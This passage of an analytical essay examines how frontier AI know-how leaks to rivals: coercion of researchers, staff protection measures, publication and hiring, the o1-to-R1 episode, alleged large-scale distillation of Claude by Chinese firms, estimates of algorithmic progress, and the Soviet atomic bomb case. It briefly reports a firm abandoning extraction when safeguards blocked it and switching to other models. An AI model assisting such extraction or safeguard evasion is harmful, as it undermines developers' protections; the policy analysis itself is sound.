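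States also have easier options. Tromblay's (2025) analysis of Chinese economic espionage describes how talent programmes have turned engineers inside American firms into sources of trade secrets. These programmes recruit people with opportunities rather than threats. A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers. In written testimony to a House committee, Yusuf Mahmood cites Anthropic's finding that such campaigns had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Hacking can also be cheap, as Hacktron's test of OpenAI showed. While methods like these work, a state has little reason to risk threatening a researcher.

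This could change as companies improve their technical security. Thieves threaten cryptocurrency owners partly because they cannot break the encryption, and a state that can no longer hack an AI company may likewise threaten the company's staff. Better computer security would still be worthwhile, but the company would also need to protect its people.

A government also runs a much smaller risk of exposure when the researcher it threatens has relatives living in its own country. American police can't arrest the officials who visit her parents, and the government can deny that the visit was a threat. She may be the only person outside the country who knows about the visit, and speaking out could make things worse for her family.

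### No public case so far

No one is publicly known to have used threats to make a frontier AI researcher reveal training methods. The reported allegations against Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder, don't include any sign that he was threatened. Jacob Coxon claimed that Chinese spies are inside OpenAI and Anthropic, but he didn't identify anyone who acted under threat. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible.

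In the nearest case, in October 2026, US authorities arrested a man accused of following and intimidating an employee of Palantir, an American data-analysis company. Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google*, citing the New York Times, reports that investigators believe he was acting for the Russian government, which wanted to frighten Palantir's staff because the company supports Ukraine. If they are right, the risk of exposure did not stop a foreign state from threatening a technology worker, though the aim was to frighten her rather than to learn what she knew.

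The lack of a public case is weak evidence that coercion does not happen, as it is for espionage in general. A victim of coercion may also stay silent because she fears for her family. Experts quoted in Antena 3's *Cel mai mare pericol pentru giganții tech nu sunt hackerii*, which relays CNN, say most companies would rather keep quiet than admit a weakness. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

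How much the absence of public cases shows depends on how often such cases become public. If one in ten does, there is nearly an even chance that none of seven cases would be public, but only about a 4 per cent chance that none of thirty would be. The absence would then be good evidence against dozens of incidents but weak evidence against a handful. If only one in a hundred becomes public, it would be unsurprising for all thirty to stay hidden.

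The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency counted about 2,900 foreign attempts in fiscal year 2025 to get sensitive information or technology from companies and universities with security clearances, Key4biz reports. That was about 7 per cent more than the year before. The reported total doesn't separate threats from friendlier approaches, so it doesn't show how common threats are.

### Protecting staff from threats

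A company can make coercion less rewarding by limiting what any one person can give away. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* suggests dividing cryptocurrency keys among several people and places, so that one victim can't hand over the money alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include a similar rule in their fourth level of protection: nobody can open the most sensitive material alone. According to AI Frontiers, the US National Security Agency began requiring two people to approve high-risk tasks after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked its secrets.

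The two-person rule protects files better than memories, because two researchers who read a recipe together will both remember it afterwards. Compartmentalisation limits what each of them learns. But it protects a researcher from threats only if the people who might threaten her believe she knows just part of the recipe.

Travel rules can keep researchers from being detained abroad. At the fourth level, staff need approval before they visit high-risk countries, and at the fifth the company may forbid some trips. The fifth level may also require staff to live on or beside the site, which would protect them from kidnappers. None of these measures protects relatives abroad, and a travel ban may stop researchers from seeing them.

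Early reporting of threats could help most, and it is fairly cheap. Suppose five people know a method and each has a 30 per cent chance of giving in to a threat. If those who refuse say nothing, a state that approaches all five in turn has an 83 per cent chance of getting the method. If the first person to refuse tells the company, and the company's response ends the campaign, the chance falls to 30 per cent. One report might not end a real campaign, but it would at least let the others prepare.

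An AI engineer at Google reported a suspected seduction attempt to the company's security team. A woman had approached him at a gym in New York, said she came from a town near his and shared his interest in climbing, and then met him again near his hotel the next day. The security team later said she was very probably a spy. Reporting it was easy because he had done nothing wrong and nobody had threatened his family.

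A researcher who has already copied a file or has an affair to hide needs more reassurance. If he expects the company to fire him, he may think it safer to keep obeying the blackmailer. The company can weaken the threat by promising to treat prompt reports leniently and to keep personal matters confidential. It can't promise immunity from prosecution, but it can pay for him to consult an independent lawyer before he decides what to say.

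At their fourth level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would also require staff with access to the most sensitive know-how to disclose relationships that might expose them to coercion. The rule could help a company offer support before anyone makes a threat. It could also backfire if people who disclose such ties lose their projects or their colleagues treat them as suspects, because staff would then have a reason to hide the ties that put them at risk. Excluding people by nationality would give those who remained a similar reason to hide their ties.

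Threatened staff will often need the government's help as well, and it is unclear how much they would get. Key4biz reports that the Trump administration dismantled the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which two government departments ran jointly to combat technology theft and export violations. The White House replied that counterintelligence arrests rose by 42 per cent in 2025. Neither the reported closure nor the arrest figure shows how quickly the FBI could protect a researcher who reported a threat.

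Protecting relatives abroad is the hardest part, since a company can't send guards to Shanghai or Tehran. The Stanford Review proposed special visas to bring AI researchers' families out of China. Visas might help parents or siblings who want to move, but others won't want to leave, and a government that uses families as leverage can refuse to let them go.

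## How methods spread without theft

Rivals would learn much of what a company knows even if it kept out every hacker, employed only loyal people and protected them all from threats. They read published research, hire the company's former staff, study its products and run their own experiments. They may also train their own models on the answers its models give, which some companies and governments regard as theft and others as normal practice.

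### What companies publish

Until about 2023, leading developers published many of their best methods. Google researchers described the transformer in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, design and sources of training data. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, data and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was also holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months.

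The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba have released the weights of many of their models, often with papers that explain how they trained them. A company that is behind loses little by publishing a method, and it may gain users and attract researchers who want credit for their work.

A company has limited power to keep a method secret on its own, because the method becomes public as soon as any one of its discoverers describes it. If five companies have found the same method, and each independently has a one-in-five chance of publishing it within a year, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one will.

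### Staff who change employers

Since 1872, California has refused to enforce most non-compete clauses, which forbid employees to work for a competitor for some time after they leave. Since 2024 the state has treated these clauses as void even if the employee signed them elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so a researcher can leave one and start at the other within days.

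A researcher who changes employers must keep her former employer's secrets, and the company can sue if she takes files. But California courts won't block her move merely because she would struggle to avoid using what she knows. She may also use her general skill and judgement, which are hard to separate from her memory of what failed.

People who change employers can bring tacit knowledge that a thief couldn't get from documents. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2025 Meta hired several researchers who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, including Shengjia Zhao, who became chief scientist of Meta's new AI laboratory. Such moves mainly help competitors in the same region. A Chinese company can also hire researchers from California, but those researchers would have to move abroad or join one of its foreign offices.

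### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The model reasoned step by step and was much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming. OpenAI didn't publish the training method. It also showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

DeepSeek released a preview of a reasoning model on 20 November 2024, 69 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. On 20 January 2025 it published the finished model, R1, with its weights and a paper describing its training. In DeepSeek's tests, R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, against 79.2 per cent for the full version of o1. OpenAI had kept its method secret, but DeepSeek had caught up on this test 130 days after o1-preview's release.

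DeepSeek may have made the same discovery independently. It had published the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. To make an experimental version called R1-Zero, its researchers took a base model, gave it problems whose answers a program could check, and rewarded correct answers. They supplied no worked examples of reasoning. During training, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent, and it began to write longer chains of reasoning. Other researchers soon reproduced the effect on a smaller scale, which suggests that the published recipe was real and not a cover story.

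Other developers reached similar results at about the same time. Google released a reasoning model in December 2024, and Moonshot AI published a method similar to DeepSeek's on the same day as R1. These companies worked on the same problems using much the same public literature, and China has many people who can do such research. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) cites a Carnegie Endowment analysis of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025. Of the authors sampled, 41 per cent worked in China and 34 per cent in the United States. Conference authors are not the whole workforce, but these figures make it unsurprising that a Chinese team would find a method soon after an American one.

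OpenAI had also given its competitors clues. It said that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, and that results improved with more training and more computing time to answer. Users could see that the model had improved most on tasks with checkable answers. In November 2023, Reuters had already reported on Q*, a secret OpenAI project in mathematical reasoning. These clues showed competitors that the approach worked, though not exactly how to do it, so they could spend heavily on it with less fear that it would fail.

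Liu (2026) reports in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* that after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers had seen people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek take large volumes of data through OpenAI's API, the interface software uses to send requests to a model. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, said there was "substantial evidence" of distillation. Outsiders have largely been unable to verify these claims.

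DeepSeek answered in a revised version of its paper, which Nature published in September 2025. It said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages used for its base model included many answers written by OpenAI's models. Some indirect distillation is therefore very likely, as it is for any developer that trains on the recent web, and it might have made the base model a better starting point. Deliberate distillation could also have saved DeepSeek time on the final version of R1, whose training began with a few thousand examples of reasoning. But distillation doesn't easily explain why the recipe worked for other people with other base models.

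Theft of OpenAI's method would fit the timing too, but nobody has published evidence of it. The hacker who got into OpenAI's messaging system in early 2023 reportedly read about GPT-4, long before o1. DeepSeek's preview came so soon after o1-preview that its researchers had probably started before OpenAI's launch. They could have been working independently, or someone could have told them what OpenAI was doing. The central idea, rewarding a model for correct answers, can be stated in one sentence, so a leak might have left no trace. Still, the public evidence best supports rediscovery, helped by OpenAI's clues and perhaps by some distillation.

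### How distillation works

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean introduced the term "knowledge distillation" in a 2015 paper. In their method, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives every possible answer. If the teacher gives one word a 70 per cent chance of coming next and another a 20 per cent chance, the student learns both figures. A competitor can't do this with a commercial model because the API doesn't reveal enough information, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains.

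A competitor can send another company's model, called the teacher, many questions or tasks, discard the poor answers and train its own model to predict the rest. Researchers call such text synthetic data and use it constantly, mostly from models they are allowed to copy. Companies routinely use the same method, called distillation, to make cheaper versions of their own large models.

DeepSeek's paper on R1 shows how effective distillation can be. The researchers took a Qwen model from Alibaba with 32 billion weights and trained it on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1. The resulting model scored 72.6 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with only 47 per cent when they trained the same base model by reinforcement learning instead. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere built a strong reasoning model, s1, from just 1,000 examples of reasoning by Google's Gemini.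 Google soon stopped showing users Gemini's raw reasoning, and Interconnects suggests the likely reason was fear of distillation.

The student picks up some of the teacher's behaviour, such as how it breaks down a problem or uses a software tool. Distillation doesn't transfer the code that trained the teacher, the record of failed experiments or the skill to design a better successor. A company that relies on it therefore has to return to the teacher's owner for each new generation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

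Reinforcement learning limits what a student model can gain from copied text. The best models have to learn from their own attempts, and producing those attempts takes most of the computing power. According to Interconnects, another model's answers can't replace these attempts, so a company still needs chips and good engineering. Training on copied text also has unpredictable results, and text from a stronger teacher sometimes makes the student worse.

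A teacher model can still help with reinforcement learning by writing problems and marking the student's attempts. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude models to grade answers, and that Alibaba used them to develop training environments and research model design. These uses are closer to getting engineering help than to copying a model. The user can learn something about how to train models, but doesn't obtain Anthropic's training recipe.

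### The accusations of 2026

In a February 2026 memo, OpenAI told the US House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek's rapid progress rested on efforts to "free-ride" on the capabilities of American models, Liu reports. Later that month, Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax as the companies behind the 16 million exchanges with Claude from fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers from using Claude to train competing models.

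Next, in June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses, according to *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026). In September, Anthropic gave a much higher figure for Alibaba and accused seven Chinese companies in all (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026). The daily averages below are the September counts divided by the number of days they cover.

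| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
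| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | | |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count | | |

The totals cover periods of different lengths, so they are a poor guide to which company did the most. Moonshot's total was nearly twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's.

Not every exchange becomes a training example. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, passed off its answers as their own models' work and kept some of the answers for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. SenseTime allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up a shell company to resell access to American models, probably to collect the conversations.

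The US government backed the companies. In April, a White House memo accused foreign organisations, mostly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. CyberScoop reports that the agencies inferred from the scale of the extraction that distillation was a critical part of China's AI industrial policy.

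China's Ministry of Commerce called the advisory groundless and without legal basis. A ministry spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). The Chinese embassy had dismissed the April memo as "pure slander" (PC Gamer, *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*).

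The accused companies have said much less. TechInformed found that none of the three named in February had responded publicly by the time it published. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba didn't answer a request for comment in June. It instead quotes Tian Feng, who said that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder" that competitors were climbing. Tian once headed a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months later.

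The ministry defends distillation in general, but Anthropic also calls the method legitimate. Anthropic objects to competitors who use false identities, stolen payment cards and other customers' stolen credentials to copy its models without permission. If the accounts were fraudulent, the fact that distillation is common does not excuse them. The breach of Anthropic's terms is a weaker complaint, because AI companies have long forbidden competitors to train on their models' answers but have rarely enforced the rule. Interconnects notes that American academics and small developers used to worry about breaking this rule, but no company acted against them. Fortune (2026) treats the boundary between theft and standard industry practice as unsettled.

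Anthropic's evidence that the exchanges took place is fairly detailed. It linked the accounts to each company through network addresses, account records and timing, and said that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched some of Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. But outsiders can't inspect the logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. It has also long supported limits on chip exports to China, and cites the campaigns in arguing for those limits. The government's advisory offers some support for Anthropic's account, though the agencies may have relied partly on information from the American developers.

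### How much distillation explains

Anthropic argued in February that the accused companies' progress depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Interconnects thought distillation was probably not a crucial factor for the Chinese developers overall. It expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to make a negligible difference to the company's next model. Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges could meaningfully improve a model, however. Interconnects estimated that together they would total 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, if each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000, compared with 20 billion in one of the post-training datasets for Olmo 3, an openly documented American model.

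The September figures weaken this judgement. Anthropic attributed about 80 times as many exchanges to DeepSeek in two weeks of July as in its whole February report, and more than nine times as many to Alibaba as it had attributed to all three companies combined in February. The number of exchanges may also matter less than their quality. DeepSeek greatly improved a smaller model with 800,000 examples, and the s1 researchers needed only 1,000. But improving a small model is easier than improving one near the frontier, so these results don't show how much Claude's answers helped the strongest Chinese models.

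Blocking distillation may be a better test of how much Chinese companies rely on it. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, argued that distilled models' abilities might not hold up over time as American companies got better at stopping the practice. EconoTimes reports that in October Anthropic said its new safeguards had left distillers with 90 to 99 per cent less data. If those early results hold and distillation was the main reason Chinese companies kept up, their next models should fall further behind.

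The test won't give a clear result, because distillers can switch to other models. Anthropic says that Zhipu first tried to copy the cyber abilities of its Fable model, gave up when safeguards got in the way, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. A single company's defences may therefore protect its own models without slowing its competitors much.

### How far behind the followers are

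In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights. Epoch combines many tests into one index of general capability and measures how long open models take to match a closed model's score. In July the UK government's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws.

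Neither figure directly measures the gap between the United States and China, although Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models. The estimates also leave out unreleased models, so they understate the lead of a developer that delays its releases. Developers can also tune their models to do well on familiar tests. Interconnects argues that Chinese companies' approach to benchmarks makes them look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are.

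A gap of a few months is weak evidence of theft because rivals can often catch up that fast without stealing anything. Suppose a company has a 90 per cent chance of getting within six months of a competitor if it has stolen the competitor's methods, and a 60 per cent chance if it hasn't. Someone who put the chance of theft at 20 per cent should then raise it only to 27 per cent on learning that the gap is under six months. The 60 per cent is an assumption, but Google and Moonshot both had reasoning models within about four months of o1-preview. An investigator would learn more from a detail that a rival was unlikely to produce independently, such as the same arbitrary settings or the same odd mistake in its code.

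The gap between open and closed models has not visibly widened since companies began to publish less. In late 2024 Epoch estimated that open models were about a year behind, and its 2026 estimate is about four months. Epoch used different methods for the two estimates, so the true change may be smaller.

Competitors might have caught up even sooner if OpenAI and Google had kept publishing. The effect of publishing less is hard to isolate, because Chinese companies also released more models, and allegedly distilled more, over the same years. Some developers also kept publishing their methods. OpenAI withheld its method for o1, but four months later DeepSeek published a working recipe for a reasoning model.

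## What stolen know-how is worth to a rival

A rival that is a few months behind can gain at most those few months by stealing the leader's methods, unless it then uses them better than the leader does. How much it gains depends on how far the stolen methods surpass its own, whether its engineers can make them work, and what else it lacks.

### A method needs chips, data and engineers

Methods and chips are complementary inputs, meaning that having more of one makes the other more valuable. Researchers often multiply the computing power used in training by the efficiency of the methods and call the product "effective compute".

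Suppose the leader has 100 units of computing power and its methods are three times as efficient as those of a rival with 20 units. The leader then has the equivalent of 300 units at the rival's efficiency. If the rival steals all the leader's methods, its effective compute rises from 20 units to 60, and the leader is still five times ahead. A rival with only two units would gain the equivalent of four more, compared with 40 for the larger rival. Theft is therefore most dangerous when the thief is a close follower that already has plenty of chips.

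Good methods can make up for some missing hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, which were competitive with leading American models on several benchmarks although DeepSeek reportedly used about a tenth of the computing power and budget. But DeepSeek also had skilled researchers and a large stock of chips, so a group without these couldn't have matched its results with the methods alone.

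Some methods need much less support. A small team can apply a new fine-tuning or prompting method to an open-weight model that someone else paid to train. The RAND team thinks these techniques may deserve particular attention because they could let people with few resources make public models more capable, including at dangerous tasks.

Data can be as hard to replace as chips. A recipe may require a million problems written and checked by experts, and a thief who copies the recipe still has to buy or produce those problems. Stolen weights already contain the results of training on them.

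### How fast methods improve

The usual historical figure, a threefold yearly saving in computing power, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers models up to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly twofold to sixfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites two similar estimates, a 2025 guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a separate analysis that found about threefold.

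Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a higher figure from newer models. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, *C*, and assumed that

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *F* is the computing power used in training, *k* is how much a model gains from more of it, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the computing power needed for the same score falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*).

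To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because Meta had trained each generation with a single recipe. On average, *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a factor of about six a year.

The plausible range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. It is wide mainly because a small change in *k* has a large effect on the result. The first two Llama generations imply annual gains of fivefold and fourfold, but Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the twentyfold figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

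Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece in its newsletter, gives a best guess for the rate of tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Its author acknowledges that the guess may be somewhat arbitrary.

The highest estimates are for catching up, the rate at which it gets cheaper to match a level of capability that some company has already reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from an institute that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, estimates that this cost fell 16- to 60-fold a year for models released between 2023 and 2025. A commenter on the paper accepted that the cost of reaching a given test score might fall 16- to 26-fold, but thought this overstated the progress in methods. A follower can also cut its costs in other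 ways, such as distilling a stronger model.

Old secrets are worth less when rivals can catch up quickly. If matching last year's best model now takes a sixteenth of the computing power it took then, a follower may soon be able to do it without stealing anything. But the figures don't show how much of the catching up already depends on leaks.

### How many months a theft could save

Frontier developers increase their training compute about fivefold a year. A rival whose methods are three times less efficient could in principle compensate by tripling its training compute, which would take about eight months at that rate (ln 3 / ln 5 = 0.68 years). Making up for a sixfold disadvantage would take about 13 months.

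These figures overstate how much a theft would narrow the gap between the rival and the leader, because the leader is improving its methods as well as adding chips. If its methods improve threefold a year and its computing power grows fivefold, its effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and takes only five months to grow threefold. The table shows what a rival would gain by stealing exactly one year's improvement in methods.

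| Yearly improvement in methods | Equivalent growth in computing power alone | Equivalent overall progress by the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | 4 months |
| 3 times | 8 months | 5 months |
| 6 times | 13 months | 6 months |
| 10 times | 17 months | 7 months |
| 50 times | 29 months | 9 months |

The last column matters most for a lead, and it varies much less than the estimates behind it. When methods improve faster, a year of improvements is more valuable, but the leader also moves ahead faster. So even a very large error in the estimated rate of progress changes the figure in that column by only a few months.

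Stolen weights and stolen methods differ in how their value changes over time. In the earlier example, the leader has 15 times the rival's effective compute, a 12-month lead if its effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. A rival that steals the weights catches up immediately. Six months later, the stolen model is six months old but still six months ahead of anything the rival could have trained itself. After a year the benefit is gone, apart from what the rival's researchers learned by using and studying the model.

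A rival that steals the methods gains nothing until it has trained a new model. It is then seven months behind instead of 12, and stays there if its methods keep improving as fast as the leader's. In this example, stolen methods are worth more than stolen weights after about seven months. But the advantage will shrink as the rival reaches the point when it would have discovered the same methods itself. A spy who keeps sending new methods would prevent this, so a lasting source is more valuable than a single large theft.

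### Why the secret share is smaller

The table assumes that the rival steals a full year of progress. But much of that progress is public, and a competent rival is already using it. Some of the rest duplicates the rival's own unpublished methods. The rival gains only from methods that it lacks and that work better than its own.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate public know-how from private know-how. They collected training compute, release dates and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of the difference in scores came from training compute, from progress shared by the whole field, and from lasting differences between companies.

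Computing power explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. The best score rose from 30 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 to 85 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, while the computing power used for training grew about 5,000-fold. Shared progress contributed more than twice as much to this rise as company-specific methods did. For small models that reached a fixed, modest score, the two contributed about equally.

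As a rough adjustment to the earlier example, if secret methods make up 30 per cent of all progress in methods, as they did at the frontier in this study, the eight months of growth in computing power fall to about two and a half months, and the 13 months to about four. If secret methods make up about half, as they did for small models, the figures are roughly four and seven months.

The true share could now be higher, because Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, whose training methods companies have guarded closely. When they added ten of these models as a check, they found that frontier progress depended somewhat less on computing power. They also had to rely on outside guesses of how much computing power several secretive companies used. They estimate that OpenAI used its computing power about ten times as efficiently as small developers did, but the estimate is so uncertain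 that OpenAI may have had no advantage.

Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After allowing for release dates, the models in the top tenth used their computing power at least 41 times as efficiently as those in the bottom tenth. Part of this variation exists because the models were built for different purposes, but it still suggests that a thief who has a company's methods can't count on getting its best results.

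Epoch AI gives another reason to expect a smaller secret share: better data may account for most of the measured progress. Some of that improvement comes from methods of filtering or generating text, which a thief can copy, but OpenAI and Anthropic also have billions of dollars in data-related costs.

The other is that a few published ideas may account for most of the rest. In experiments the newsletter describes, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older network design, the LSTM, in training runs of 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10^16. Some of the apparent progress from new inventions may therefore come from old ones that help more as developers use more computing power. The experiments were tiny by commercial standards, so the researchers had to extrapolate by about five orders of magnitude to reach the scale of real models.

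If secret methods behave like the transformer, a rival with few chips will gain less from them than their owner does. According to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), the more computing power a developer has, the more such methods multiply it. The paper also mentions innovations that suit only one company's combination of models, hardware and software. These would be worth little to anyone else.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

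The best-documented case of a state stealing technical know-how is the Soviet Union's theft of atomic bomb secrets. Soviet spies made up less than 0.1 per cent of the people who worked on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, but they delivered about 10,000 pages of technical material.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had fled to Britain, worked on the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos and described its design to Soviet intelligence. Theodore Hall, who was 19 when he offered his help, independently supplied the same design. Others passed on plans for the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, information about a Canadian reactor, and a tiny sample of enriched uranium. The spies acted mostly out of communist conviction, and Hall also wanted to prevent an American monopoly on the bomb.

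The stolen design was especially valuable because it used plutonium, which the Soviet Union could make more easily than highly enriched uranium. In this design, called an implosion bomb, explosives squeeze a plutonium core until a chain reaction starts. A simpler bomb fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another, but the Soviet Union had mainly low-grade ore and would have needed more time and money to enrich enough of it. The design thus helped it get around Western efforts to buy up the world's best uranium, much as a stolen training method that needed fewer chips would weaken controls on chip exports.

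Soviet leaders distrusted the stolen information. Having two sources made it less likely that the bomb design was American disinformation, but scientists still checked and recalculated it at length. They could do this because Soviet physics was already strong. Stalin chose to follow the American route closely because he judged it the fastest and most reliable, and the bomb tested on 29 August 1949 was a copy of the American one.

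The United States took about three years from the start of the Manhattan Project to its first test. The Soviet Union took four years from the start of its full-scale effort in August 1945, although it had the bomb design from the beginning. Its main bottleneck was obtaining uranium and building the industry to turn it into plutonium. Soviet teams found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany, which the project's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, thought had saved about a year. The first Soviet reactor that could produce plutonium in quantity did not start until June 1948.

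The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, which implies that espionage saved about two to three years. His estimate rests on expert judgement rather than a model. It is consistent with Soviet scientists' 1951 test of a lighter, more powerful bomb of their own design.

Michael Gordin, another historian, is less sure that espionage saved time. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), he argues that the work of checking the material may have offset the time saved, but he accepts that espionage greatly reduced uncertainty. Still, checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, so some net saving seems likely.

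Reducing uncertainty would help an AI developer too. Suppose a large training run costs $100 million and an untested method has an even chance of working. Developers who try such methods one after another will pay for one failed run, on average, before they succeed. A thief who knows which method worked can skip that run, even if its engineers have to rebuild everything else.

Holloway's figure of two or three years doesn't apply to AI, where followers are only months behind. But the case supports the narrower conclusions that stolen know-how can help even when physical inputs are the main constraint, and that a recipient with good scientists of its own can use far more of it.

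### What documents leave out

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and can't fully write down, such as riding a bicycle. If much of a leading company's advantage is tacit, a thief who copies every document will still lack part of it.

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser, which a Canadian laboratory had already built. Even with written descriptions available, the only groups that succeeded had been in contact with people who had a working laser. Certain electrical leads had to be short, for example, and some builders kept them short because they had copied a working machine, before they understood that the length mattered.

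Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea to nuclear weapons in a 1995 article based on interviews with American weapons designers. The designers used elaborate computer programs to predict how a bomb would behave, but said it took judgement and experience to know when to trust the results. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, some of the ability to build nuclear weapons could disappear even if the documents survived, and later builders would have to reinvent what was lost.

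The British bomb complicates this argument. Several British scientists, including Fuchs, had worked at Los Alamos, so Britain had people with direct experience as well as information. Britain still took more than five years to get from the government's decision in January 1947 to the first test in October 1952. It also had to build reactors and produce plutonium, so a lack of skill can't explain the whole delay.

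AI research relies partly on tacit knowledge, including what researchers call "taste", a sense of which experiment is worth trying next. A rival that steals a recipe learns what worked on the leader's chips and data, but not necessarily what to change when its own training run behaves differently.

There are three good reasons to think this protects AI companies less than it protected weapons laboratories. The first is that much of the know-how is in code, which a thief can run without understanding it. A copied training program includes small settings that nobody thought to explain, just as a copied laser had short leads. The copy is most useful if the thief has similar hardware. A thief with different chips will have to rewrite some of the code and may lose the details that made it work.

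A rival can also hire people with the missing skill, most easily in its own region. One experienced hire may be able to explain what stolen documents leave unclear, though someone who left the developer two years ago may not recognise the current methods.

AI assistants may now supply the skill needed to use stolen know-how. An assistant can explain unfamiliar code, adapt it to other chips and suggest why a training run is failing, and it can help every engineer at once. Its training data may include little about methods that companies have kept secret, but the stolen files would fill some of that gap. Nobody has publicly tested how much an assistant helps a team reproduce a stolen frontier recipe. One way to test this would be to give two similar teams a company's documents and let only one of them use the assistant.

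Tacit knowledge therefore probably slows a capable thief more than it stops one. It hinders a rival without experienced engineers more, and such a rival would also find it harder to get chips and data.

### What the AI 2027 forecast assumed about theft

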